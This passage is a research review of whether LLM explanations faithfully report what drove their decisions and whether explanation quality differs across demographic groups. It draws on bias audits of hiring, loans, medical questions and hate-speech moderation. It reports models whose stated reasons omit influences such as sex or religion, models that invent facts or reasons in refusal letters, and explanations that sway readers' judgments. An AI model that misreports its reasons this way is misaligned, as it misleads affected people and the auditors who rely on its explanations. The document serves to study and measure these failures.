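Sex affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never cited it. GPT-3.5's explanations never cited it either, although it had the second-largest effect on that model's answers. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.81 because its explanations always cited the most influential concept. A model can therefore score well even if its explanations never cite a protected attribute that affects its answers, so an auditor has to look at the figures for each concept.

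### Caution and reversed stereotypes

Much of the effect of sex on Claude's answers came from caution. When the question left out the people's sexes, Claude chose the person talking softly 84% of the time. When the question included them, Claude usually answered "not enough info" and explained that the text was ambiguous, although it was just as ambiguous without them. Matton and colleagues think that safety training, which discourages answers that might repeat a stereotype, probably caused the difference. A developer may want this behaviour, but the explanation still doesn't mention that the people's sexes triggered it.

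Some of the effect looks like ordinary prejudice. Claude chose the person talking softly 26% of the time when that person was a man and 5% of the time when she was a woman, which fits the stereotype that women are irrational. GPT-3.5, by contrast, chose the woman more often than the man in both versions.

GPT-3.5 also went against a stereotype in a question about two office workers, one who uses a wheelchair and one who jogs after work. Asked who was productive, it chose the wheelchair user, who was typing on a laptop, 22% of the time and the jogger 4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two descriptions, it was less than a fifth as likely to choose the person with the laptop. None of its explanations cited physical ability. The formula for the causal effect ignores direction, so it detects these cases as easily as the stereotyped ones, while an audit that counted only stereotyped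 answers would miss them.

Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true order could be different. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its omissions were arguably worse than GPT-4o's because they more often concerned social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concerned its own caution.

Telling the LLMs to avoid stereotypes made little difference for GPT-4o and Claude, but GPT-3.5's score fell to 0.61. GPT-3.5 declined to choose more often, so the people's behaviour had less effect on its answers, but its explanations cited behaviour as before.

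LLMs also leave influences unrelated to social groups out of their explanations. Matton and colleagues gave the same three LLMs 30 questions from medical licensing exams. In one question, a patient had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. An attempt to hide prejudice can't explain omissions like this one, so a missing stereotype isn't by itself a sign of concealment.

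### Mistakes by the assisting LLM

Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts, write the changed questions and decide which concepts each explanation cited. They checked 50 changed questions from each dataset by hand and found errors in 6% of the BBQ questions and 10% of the medical ones. Sometimes GPT-4o changed a detail in one sentence but not in another, or changed something else as well.

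One such error affects a question about who was trying to buy drugs, a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices. As a test subject, GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices more than twice as often when that person was a Black man instead of a White woman. But as the assistant, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race and had also changed sex. The result therefore shows that the people's identities affected the answer, but does not establish that race did.

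Removing a concept from a text may also fail to hide it. If a patient's description no longer includes the word "anorexic" but still mentions refused meals, an LLM can still infer the diagnosis. The measured effect of the diagnosis will then be too small, and an explanation that cites it will look less faithful than it is.

### Job, loan and university applications

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic decisions than the BBQ questions, which are odd by design. Seven LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B, decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Another LLM read a few applications, guessed what might sway a decision and wrote pairs of applications that differed only in that respect.

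The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount and, among the pairs where the decision changed, the LLM cited it in its reasoning no more than 30% of the time.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude approved one and rejected the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which Claude treated as too serious to overcome when it rejected the application, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other.

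Sex affected the loan decisions of five of the seven LLMs by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and the hiring decisions of five by 2.8 to 5.1 points. All of these biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. The job was in software engineering, where the usual stereotype would favour men. Safety training may have overcorrected, but the experiment can't show that. It included only one kind of job, so it also can't show whether a man applying to be a nurse would do worse.

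The method seems fairly reliable. When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so, the method detected 34 of the 40 biases. Individual results still need some caution because about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more than the other LLMs. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in the loan task it would note an applicant's background and call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers count such a denial as a mention. If the background did affect the decision, the denial would be worse than not mentioning the background, but their method would not flag the denial.

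### Why the income task looked different

These results seem to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common in the income task. That study used newer LLMs than Matton and colleagues did, but this can't be the main reason for the apparent conflict. Arcuschin and colleagues tested one of the same LLMs, Gemma 3 27B, and found that it favoured women for the software job by 5 points without citing sex.

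The type of question probably matters more. Gemma's explanations gave observers a much smaller gain on BBQ questions than on the other tasks. Matton and colleagues found a similar contrast. All three LLMs scored 0.95 on the five of the study's 30 questions that had a fairly clear answer, such as who stayed in the car when the text describes one person staying in the driver's seat. A stereotype has less influence when the evidence settles the answer, so explanations have less to leave out.

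The income task falls in between. A description of someone's job, education and hours leaves some doubt about their income, but much less than a bake sale leaves about their competence. An LLM can also openly cite sex when it predicts an income, because women earned less than men in 1994, but it could hardly give sex as a reason for rejecting a job candidate.

The relative risk in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* can miss explanations that leave out sex, because it also counts pairs where changing sex did not change the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked only at pairs where the decision changed.

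*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises another objection to changing one concept at a time, which is that this can miss combinations. Suppose an LLM counts being unmarried against women but not against men. Changing only a man's marital status would then have no effect, and the test would not show how the LLM treats unmarried women.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to newer LLMs, using the same 100 BBQ questions. They calculated causal effects with a slightly different formula, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

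| LLM | Correlation between causal and implied effects | Normalized Simulatability Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 10.2% |

The LLM with the highest correlation helped observers the least. With only three LLMs and large margins of error, the reversed order could be chance. But such high correlations alongside such small gains suggest that the two measures capture different things. Explanations that cite what the two people were doing, which often does matter, may produce a good correlation without doing much to help an observer predict the LLM's next answer.

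The LLM that Luo and colleagues used to help write the changed questions often confused the two people, so the team had to rename them "Person 1" and "Person 2" throughout. Similar mix-ups could explain some of the unfaithfulness reported in earlier studies of this kind.

### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

Instead of trying to make the explanation confess to a stereotype, Luo and colleagues take the stereotype's trigger out of the question:

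1. The LLM answers and explains its answer.
2. An assisting LLM lists the concepts that the explanation doesn't credit.
3. It deletes them from the question.
4. The original LLM answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and this answer and its explanation replace the old ones.

If an LLM declines a loan and cites only the loan's length and a missed payment, the applicant's sex is deleted from the form and the LLM decides again. This doesn't explain the original decision, but it gives the applicant a new one that the deleted information can't have influenced.

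On the BBQ questions, this raised Gemma 4 12B's correlation from 0.62 to 0.82. For Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the number of influential concepts that the explanations left out from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different concepts each time it answered, so each run deleted different ones.

The method can't correct an explanation that cites something irrelevant. It also treats concepts as independent, which they seldom are in a loan application. An application may still include a woman's first name or a gap in employment for maternity leave after the word "female" is removed. Unless the assisting LLM deletes those as well, their association with sex can still affect the new decision.

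## Whether different groups get equally accurate and full explanations

An LLM that explains another system's decisions may explain them better to some people than to others. For example, the invented loan classifier might decline two applicants for the same reasons, but the LLM might correctly give the loan's length as the main reason in only one of their letters.

Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *Auditing Biases*, distinguish explanation bias from explanation unfairness, and argue that bias may sometimes be desirable, but not when it leads to unfairness. One way to draw the line is to call any systematic difference between groups' explanations a bias, and to call it unfair if it leaves one group worse informed or worse treated. For example, a lender might help both a pensioner and a student by explaining a 30-year mortgage differently to each. It would be unfair if the lender's letters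 gave pensioners the wrong reason for a decision more often.

Bilal and colleagues warned in 2025 that an LLM explaining a recruitment decision might give stereotyped reasons that favour men. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured differences between groups in letters that LLMs wrote from SHAP values.

### Three versions of each letter

The researchers trained a random forest on each of four datasets, without the protected attributes. They linked each unfavourable prediction to a decision, which was hypothetical for three of the datasets.

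| Dataset | Prediction | Decision | Groups compared by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German loan applicants | Bad credit risk | Loan refused | Sex, age, foreign worker or not |
| Saudi employees | Leaving the company | Promotion refused | Sex, age, health issues |
| Portuguese students | Failing the final year | Remedial classes | Sex, age, health |
| US law school applicants | Failing the bar exam | Admission refused | Sex, race |

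Five LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 14B) wrote letters to 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each dataset. The prompt contained the person's details, comparisons with people who had received the favourable decision, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. It also stated that the classifier had not used the protected attributes. Each letter could be at most 250 words long and had to suggest next steps for the person.

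Each LLM wrote to each person under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, left them out, or changed one of them, for example by listing a woman as a man, while keeping everything else the same.

The researchers measured value, sign and rank accuracy, using another LLM, Grok 4.20, as the extractor. When they checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct. They also checked the extractions behind every significant difference.

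Men and women differ in more than their sex. In the Saudi data, for instance, the women tended to have less work experience. The three conditions allow five comparisons, which help to separate these influences:

| Letters compared | What a difference would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Women's and men's, with sex disclosed | The groups get different explanations, for whatever reason |
| Women's and men's, with sex withheld | The other features cause a difference |
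| The same women's, with sex disclosed and withheld | Disclosing their sex changes the letter |
| The same women's, listed as women and as men | The sex given in the prompt changes the letter |
| Those of women listed as men, and of actual men | The other features cause a difference even when the LLM sees the same sex |

### When expectations override the evidence

In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This contradicted the SHAP values in the prompt, although it sounds sensible. An employee who believes such a letter may wait to gain more experience before asking for promotion again, even though their experience was already helping them.

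This error affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of letters to women and 70% of letters to men. The gap by age was almost the same, with 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older employees.

The swapped letters show that GPT-4o-mini was not reacting to age itself. When the researchers listed the younger employees as older, its accuracy hardly changed, from 34% to 32%. Its accuracy for these relabelled employees was still much lower than for people who really were older, at 31% against 68%. (The 31% differs from the 32% because this comparison matched people on their other protected attributes.) The younger employees' other details must therefore have caused the errors.

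GPT-4o-mini's tendency to rank the checking account first had a similar effect in the German loan data. The checking account was actually the most important feature for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the top feature in 90% of letters to men and 65% of those to women. When the prompt left out the protected attributes, the same tendency made its rankings less accurate for applicants aged 30 or over (64%) than for younger ones (86%).

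The researchers found 19 significant differences in accuracy and listed the cause of six as unclear. Some of these went against the general pattern. In the Saudi data, for example, Mistral Large ranked the features more accurately for women listed as men than for actual men.

### Inventing a reason for the decision

Some people, including 33% of the students, received an unfavourable decision even though their three most important features all counted in their favour. The researchers had assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing, which covered 100 of the 130 students in the test data. They set the thresholds to get enough unfavourable decisions to study. A student with a good record could therefore be assigned remedial classes because the threshold was so low.

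An accurate letter would have explained that. Instead, Ministral and Mistral Large often described a strength as a weakness, telling students who had never failed a class things like "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". This situation was more common among students in poor health (44%) than among the others (25%). When health was withheld, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83% for students in poor health and 92% for the rest, and Ministral's was 56% and 75%.

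These errors may be rarer in practice, since few schools would send three-quarters of their students to remedial classes. But a cautious lender could create the same problem. The loan classifier in this study refused anyone with at least a 25% predicted chance of being a bad risk, so the LLM could have to justify refusing an applicant who was much more likely than not to repay.

GPT-4o-mini also sometimes changed the facts. In explanations to Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might reflect a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced the employee's real answer with the most common one among employees who got the promotion, then based its explanation on that answer.

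None of the 19 differences in accuracy between groups appeared in explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Both models made few mistakes for any group, so their error rates could not differ much between groups. For example, Claude presented only 3% of favourable features as unfavourable, compared with 51% to 59% for the two small models. With 100 people per dataset, though, the study could have missed small differences.

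### When the protected attribute changes the content

Claude was accurate for all groups, but its letters differed by race. When the prompt disclosed race and sex, it told 38% of non-white law school applicants something like "your gender and race played no role in this decision", compared with 12% of white applicants. The figure for Hispanic applicants was 60%.

The applicants' listed race triggered the disclaimer. When the researchers listed the non-white applicants as white, the share of explanations containing it fell from 38% to 10%. When they withheld race and sex, the share fell to 8%. Disclaimers could still appear because the prompt still mentioned that the classifier had not used these attributes.

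The disclaimer takes up space in a 250-word letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues counted how many features outside the three most important ones each letter mentioned. Letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of these secondary features on average, compared with 23.6% for letters without one. For non-white applicants, disclosing race and sex reduced the share from 28.0% to 14.7%.

The law data had only three secondary features, so the drop from 28.0% to 14.7% means that the average non-white applicant lost less than half a feature (from 0.84 to 0.44), and none of the three most important ones. These figures compare two letters to the same people. The study does not list a significant difference in secondary features between white and non-white applicants when the prompt disclosed their race.

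The disclaimer may do more harm by misleading applicants. The random forest did not receive race, but it could have relied on proxies for it, so the statement "Your race played no role" may be false. It could discourage an applicant from challenging a decision that depended on such a proxy. The researchers did not examine whether the random forests were fair, so nobody can tell from this study whether the reassurance was justified.

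GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of its letters to students in poor health and 1.8% of its letters to the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it. In one letter, the model wrote that "very bad" health could significantly affect the student's ability to focus and do well in school. When the researchers listed healthy students as being in bad health, the share of letters that mentioned health rose from 1.8% to 43.9%.

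Other differences in content came from the applicants' records. The LLMs tended to mention secondary features that made the applicant look good. In the law data, they mentioned undergraduate grades in 45% of letters when the applicant's average was above that of accepted applicants, and in 25% when it was below. More women than men had above-average grades. Claude mentioned grades in 54% of letters to women but 13% of letters to men listed as women, so the label "female" did not explain the higher rate for women.

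Van den Bulck and colleagues think such a difference can be legitimate because it makes the letter fit the person. They think differences that come from the protected attribute alone generally aren't legitimate. This rule is useful for judging the choice of content, but not for judging accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes about work experience also came from the employees' records, and they were still unfair to the people who received the letters.

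The researchers count 34 significant differences in content, 17 of them in Claude's letters, but there are far fewer separate problems. Claude's disclaimers mention race and sex together, so the researchers count a single pattern three times, as a difference in mentions of race, in mentions of sex and in the overall share of protected attributes mentioned.

### Differences in tone

To measure tone, the researchers counted the positive and negative words in each letter, using a standard list of about 6,800 words:

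net sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

A letter with 14 positive and 6 negative words scores 8/20 = 0.4. Replacing one positive word with a negative one lowers the score to 0.3.

The tone of GPT-4.1's letters to students scored an average of 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, with higher scores meaning a more positive tone. The difference was no longer significant when the prompt left out the student's sex. When the researchers listed the girls as boys, their average fell to 0.36. So GPT-4.1 wrote slightly more gloomily to students listed as boys, perhaps because boys tend to do worse at school. The letters didn't mention the student's sex, so a boy reading his would have no sign that it had affected the tone.

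Age had a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote more negatively to loan applicants aged 30 or over when the prompt gave their age as 25, and Mistral Large wrote more negatively to students under 17 when the prompt included their age. Bad health also made GPT-4o-mini's letters more negative, mostly those that mentioned it.

Ministral was an exception. It wrote more negatively to female loan applicants even when the prompt listed them as men (0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men). More of the women had overdrawn checking accounts, which Ministral tended to call "a red flag", but this didn't explain most of the difference.

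These effects are small. In a letter with 20 positive or negative words, the gap between boys and girls is less than one word. The word list was also made for product reviews and ignores context. In the loan data, it counts "risk" as negative, and the word appeared about 2.4 times per letter because the LLMs were explaining a prediction of "bad credit risk". This doesn't distort comparisons within a dataset, but it makes the score a crude guide to how a letter would feel to its reader.

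### What withholding attributes can fix

Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone. Race can't trigger a disclaimer if the explainer never receives it. The errors about work experience and checking accounts remained, because those features were still in the prompt. Better LLMs avoided those errors but still wrote disclaimers if the prompt disclosed race. Only Claude and GPT-4.1, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant differences between groups.

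For weaker LLMs, withholding the protected attributes could create new errors. Among 38 Saudi employees with outside job offers, GPT-4o-mini misstated the number of offers in 6 letters when it had the attributes and in 20 when it didn't. Its value accuracy for women also fell from 95.6% to 84.2% without them. But Ministral's sign accuracy for employees aged 21 to 30 rose from 69% to 81% when the attributes were withheld. It isn't clear why withholding them had these effects.

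An LLM may also infer details that the prompt leaves out. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which the prose of résumés still revealed identifying information after the obvious details were removed. The prompts for the refusal letters contained a short list of features, which probably revealed less than a full résumé or a doctor's notes would. In medicine, a letter may also need the patient's age or sex to make sense.

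The better LLMs cost more. Claude's output was 25 times as expensive as GPT-4o-mini's at the time of the study. Some organisations also prefer small models they can run on their own computers, so they don't have to send applicants' details to another company. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that these organisations may end up sending less accurate letters, which would affect some groups more than others.

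The evidence the explainer receives may also vary in quality between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* cites an earlier audit of LIME-based explanations in finance, health care, university admissions and criminal justice. The audit found that the explanations matched the classifier much better for some groups than for others.

### Changing only the name

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, by Veldanda (2026), each prompt describes a person and states a decision, such as a rejected job application, and the LLM has to explain it. The study uses no SHAP values or separate classifier. Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice. The prompts in a pair differ only in what they reveal about the person's sex, race, age or religion, mostly through a name. Five LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded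 to every prompt, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, two of them new. The measures included word count, number of distinct reasons, tone and reading level.

The Hedging Density Score measures how cautiously an explanation is worded. It counts words and phrases that express uncertainty, each with a weight from 1 to 3, and divides by the length of the text:

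hedging score = sum of (weight × number of uses) / number of words

"Unclear" has a weight of 3, "might" has 2 and "typically" has 1. A 100-word explanation that uses "unclear" once, "might" twice and "typically" once scores (3 + 4 + 1) / 100 = 0.08. The scores in a pair differed by 0.0096 on average, or about one extra "typically" per 100 words. "Insufficient" also has a weight of 3. This makes sense for "the information is insufficient", but "your income was insufficient" gets the same score even though it is a blunt statement.

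The Explanation Faithfulness Proxy measures how much the explanation changes when the decision does. Veldanda had the same LLM justify the opposite decision about the same person, then turned both texts into vectors:

proxy score = 1 − cosine similarity (explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

The score is zero if an LLM writes "We considered all aspects of your application" after both a refusal and an approval, and higher if it gives quite different reasons for each. Despite its name, the proxy can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because Veldanda, not a classifier, chose the decisions. A high score may just mean that the LLM is good at justifying whatever decision it receives. Veldanda treats the results as exploratory and calls for human evaluation.

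### Differences that can't be negative

Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², but the test used can't distinguish bias from ordinary variation in wording.

For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two explanations' scores, then tested whether the typical difference was greater than zero. Absolute differences are never negative, so the test will detect a "disparity" whenever enough pairs have different scores.

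Suppose a lender sends five pairs of letters to applicants called Greg and Todd, both White men. Greg's letters are longer than Todd's by 3, −2, 1, −4 and 2 words, so the average difference is zero. Without the minus signs, the average is 2.4 words and all five differences are positive. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, all five would be positive once in 32 times, so the test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as a significant disparity between Greg and Todd.

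With 400 pairs that all differ, the smallest possible p-value in this test is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Veldanda's p-values, corrected for testing eight measures, range from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶², so they show little more than that almost all the pairs differed. The number of distinct reasons has the largest p-value, probably because two explanations can easily contain the same number of reasons.

The effect sizes have the same problem. Veldanda divides the average difference by its standard deviation and calls anything from 0.8 upwards large. If the original differences were pure noise, following a normal distribution around zero, this calculation would give:

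√(2/π) / √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.3

All eight reported values lie between 0.46 and 0.86, which is smaller than noise of this kind would produce. A few pairs with very large differences seem to have raised the standard deviation and so lowered the values. Religion has the highest average, but a higher value can simply mean that the differences were more alike in size, so comparing the values between groups is not very informative either.

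Veldanda used greedy decoding, which removes most random variation when the prompt is identical. But changing the name changes the prompt. If the new name makes "however" slightly more probable than "although" in the first sentence, the rest of the explanation may differ, even if the LLM associates nothing in particular with the name.

### Two names from the same group

A control could measure this variation by comparing explanations for two names from the same group. If explanations for Greg and Todd differ as much as those for Greg and Jamal, the difference between Greg's and Jamal's explanations is not evidence of racial bias. Veldanda reports no such comparison.

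A study of answers in Brazilian Portuguese suggests that the ordinary variation could be large. *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models* (Vasconcelos and Canedo, 2026) compared pairs of answers by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek. When only a protected attribute changed, 79% of the pairs failed a similarity test. When only an irrelevant detail changed, such as a hobby, favourite food or pet, 70% failed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second test had looser limits on wording and tone but also counted changed decisions as failures.

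Researchers who study decisions have begun to use such controls. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job applicants, borrowers and patients. Some rankings used only names from one race and sex, to measure how often the method would find a group difference where none existed. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or sex groups remained significant after correction. Young and Matthews used several names for each group in their study of pain treatment and also measured how often an LLM changed its answer to an identical prompt. None of their 1,386 comparisons across 24 set-ups remained significant after correction. They saved the LLMs' short reasons for each decision but didn't analyse them, so the results provide little evidence about explanations.

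Differences between groups sometimes remain after researchers use a control. In a test described in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), researchers added one word to a person's description. On average across five LLMs, adding "Black" raised the score on a selection task by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while the neutral control word "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The larger shift for "Black" therefore can't be explained by the addition of a word alone.

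Dropping the minus signs can also hide a real bias. Suppose an LLM suggests a next step in 30% of its letters, whoever receives them. Exactly one letter will contain a suggestion in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, even without bias. Now suppose it makes a suggestion in 40% of letters to men and 20% of letters to women. That figure rises by only two points, to 44%, even though men are now twice as likely to get the advice.

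Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general formula for any yes-or-no outcome:

share of pairs that differ = average disagreement within each group + (difference between the groups' rates)²

In the example, two letters to men would differ 48% of the time and two letters to women 32% of the time, an average of 40%. A letter to a man and a letter to a woman would differ 44% of the time, because the squared difference adds 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Squaring makes a moderate bias almost invisible. The bias is clear when the direction is recorded, since only the man gets a suggestion in 32% of these mixed pairs and only the woman in 12%.

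Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often LLMs that make medical decisions change their decision between identical runs. Their main model did so in 8.7% of comparisons, and the rate across six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. One model's decisions still varied between identical runs under greedy decoding.

Van den Bulck and colleagues avoided the main problem by keeping the direction of each difference. Ordinary variation makes some letters better and others worse, so it would seldom produce disclaimer rates of 38% for one group and 12% for another. But they used only one letter per prompt and one wording of the instructions, so repeating the study with other wordings would show how reliable its smaller results are.

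### Which groups got shorter explanations

Veldanda also reports signed differences between groups, which are much better evidence. The table gives the average difference on three measures. A positive number means the first group scored higher, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Reading level (school grades) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
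| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | −0.46 |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | −0.14 |
| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.58* |
| People who differ in more than one attribute | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.26 |

Differences in tone and in the use of technical terms were close to zero for every comparison. The paper's table of directions leaves out the hedging score and the faithfulness proxy, so it doesn't show whether either favoured a particular group.

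Women got longer explanations with more reasons than men did. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and used slightly harder language. These results do not match the paper's opening example, where a White man gets the helpful rejection and a Black woman gets the curt one. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter on average, a difference that was not significant, and contained slightly more reasons.

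The four significant results also warrant some caution. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 uncorrected tests. The 40 pairs about religion come from only eight situations, each explained by five LLMs, so a single unusual situation could change the average considerably.

Qwen3 32B may have affected the averages even more. The two explanations in each of its pairs differed by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Sometimes it wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. These gaps may have a technical cause, although they look like severe discrimination. Veldanda limited replies to 512 tokens and deleted any reasoning Qwen3 wrote before its explanation. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, only a few words of explanation would be left, whatever the name.

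Veldanda recommends choosing an LLM with small differences between groups, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking is based on absolute values, so it may mainly reflect which LLMs vary their wording least. Rankings from other audits are also unreliable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit methods on ten LLMs and finds that they generally disagree on which LLMs are most biased. The methods seemed to agree about age bias, but that agreement was no longer significant under stricter rules about which results to include.

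### Asking the explainer to be fair

Veldanda tried two instructions on the two LLMs with the largest differences. One told the LLM to ignore all personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The other asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone. Both greatly reduced the average difference in the faithfulness proxy:

| LLM | No instruction | Ignore personal characteristics | Explain equally well |
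| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.344 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

Veldanda points out that this could be good or bad. The LLMs may have started either to adapt their reasons to the decision equally well for everyone or to write equally vague explanations for everyone. The proxy shows no difference between groups in either case, so someone would have to read the explanations to tell which happened.

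The instructions made little difference otherwise. They slightly reduced the gap in the number of reasons for GPT-OSS but had no significant effect on length, tone, hedging, vocabulary or reading level for either LLM. When Veldanda told Qwen3 to ignore personal characteristics, its average difference in length rose from 74 to 101 words, although the increase could be due to chance.

Veldanda suggests that LLMs learn these differences in style during training and that instructions can't remove them. But instructions would also fail to remove the differences if most of them were ordinary variation in wording. An LLM can follow an instruction to ignore a person's race perfectly and still write 90 words in one letter and 110 in the next.

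The health example from the student data is clearer evidence that an instruction may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini gave poor health as a reason for the decision even though its prompt stated that the classifier had not used the student's health. Deleting the line with the student's health stopped this almost completely.

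## What the explanations do to readers' judgement

The harm from a wrong explanation depends on what readers do with it. For example, a staff member reviewing a refusal may let a bad decision stand. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a system that is wrong. They can't measure it by asking readers how much they like an explanation. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's best explanations to human ones, but those explanations were all for correct labels. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to record what readers decide in cases the system gets wrong.

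### Arguing for and against a label

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, took 100 tweets from a dataset in which three people had labelled each tweet. The sample had 25 tweets that all three had called hateful, 25 that two had, 25 that one had, and 25 that none had. GPT-3 wrote two explanations for each tweet, one of why it was hateful and one of why it was not. The prompts asked for an explanation but did not tell GPT-3 to persuade, unlike the prompts that led to selective evidence and reframed questions in the study by Ajwani and colleagues.

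One tweet said that people should ban the Nazis before worrying about its writer. GPT-3 wrote one explanation saying the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, and another saying it was not hateful because it only suggested dealing with Nazis first. On a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), three readers who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read the explanation that it was hateful rated it 4, 1 and 4, and three who read the explanation that it was not rated it 2, 1 and 1.

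The researchers tested eight versions of each tweet on 2,400 people, with three readers per version. Some versions used longer arguments, which GPT-3 wrote after being told to think step by step. Another gave only the tweet's context. The table shows the average ratings, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the first row.

| What readers saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
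| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that it is hateful | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Long argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Long argument that it is not | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both long arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context | 2.82* | 4.05 |

The short arguments moved readers' ratings of non-hateful tweets by almost half a point in whichever direction GPT-3 argued. When readers saw arguments for both sides, the average ratings hardly changed.

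Readers' decisions can change even when the average rating doesn't. Suppose readers rate one tweet 2 and another 4, and readers who see both arguments rate the first 4 and the second 2. The average is 3 each time, but both tweets have changed label. Wang and colleagues therefore also labelled each tweet by majority vote, counting 1 and 2 as non-hateful and 4 and 5 as hateful, and compared this label with the one from readers who had seen only the tweet. By this measure, explanations led readers to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, and many misclassifications remained when readers saw both short arguments.

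"Misclassify" is a strong word here, because the study judged answers against the first group's opinion, not the dataset's label. Without explanations, readers gave the supposedly non-hateful tweets an average of 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the midpoint. A good argument could therefore move readers towards the dataset's label and still count as misleading them.

Some labels would also have changed by chance, since different people rated each version. If 70% of all readers would call a tweet non-hateful and the rest hateful, two groups of three would reach different majority verdicts about 34% of the time, even if neither saw an explanation. With 90% agreement, they would differ about 5% of the time. The original annotators had disagreed about half the tweets in the study. If agreement was 70% for that half and 90% for the other, about 20% of labels would change by chance. The study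 didn't measure this with a second group that saw no explanations, so the shifts in average ratings are better evidence that GPT-3's arguments influenced readers.

Fewer tweets changed label when readers saw both long arguments (173 words together, on average) than when they saw both short ones (75 words), possibly because the long arguments were more evenly matched. For non-hateful tweets, readers who saw only one argument had rated the short argument for "hateful" more persuasive than the correct one, at 3.37 against 3.03 out of 5. The long arguments scored 3.27 and 3.21.

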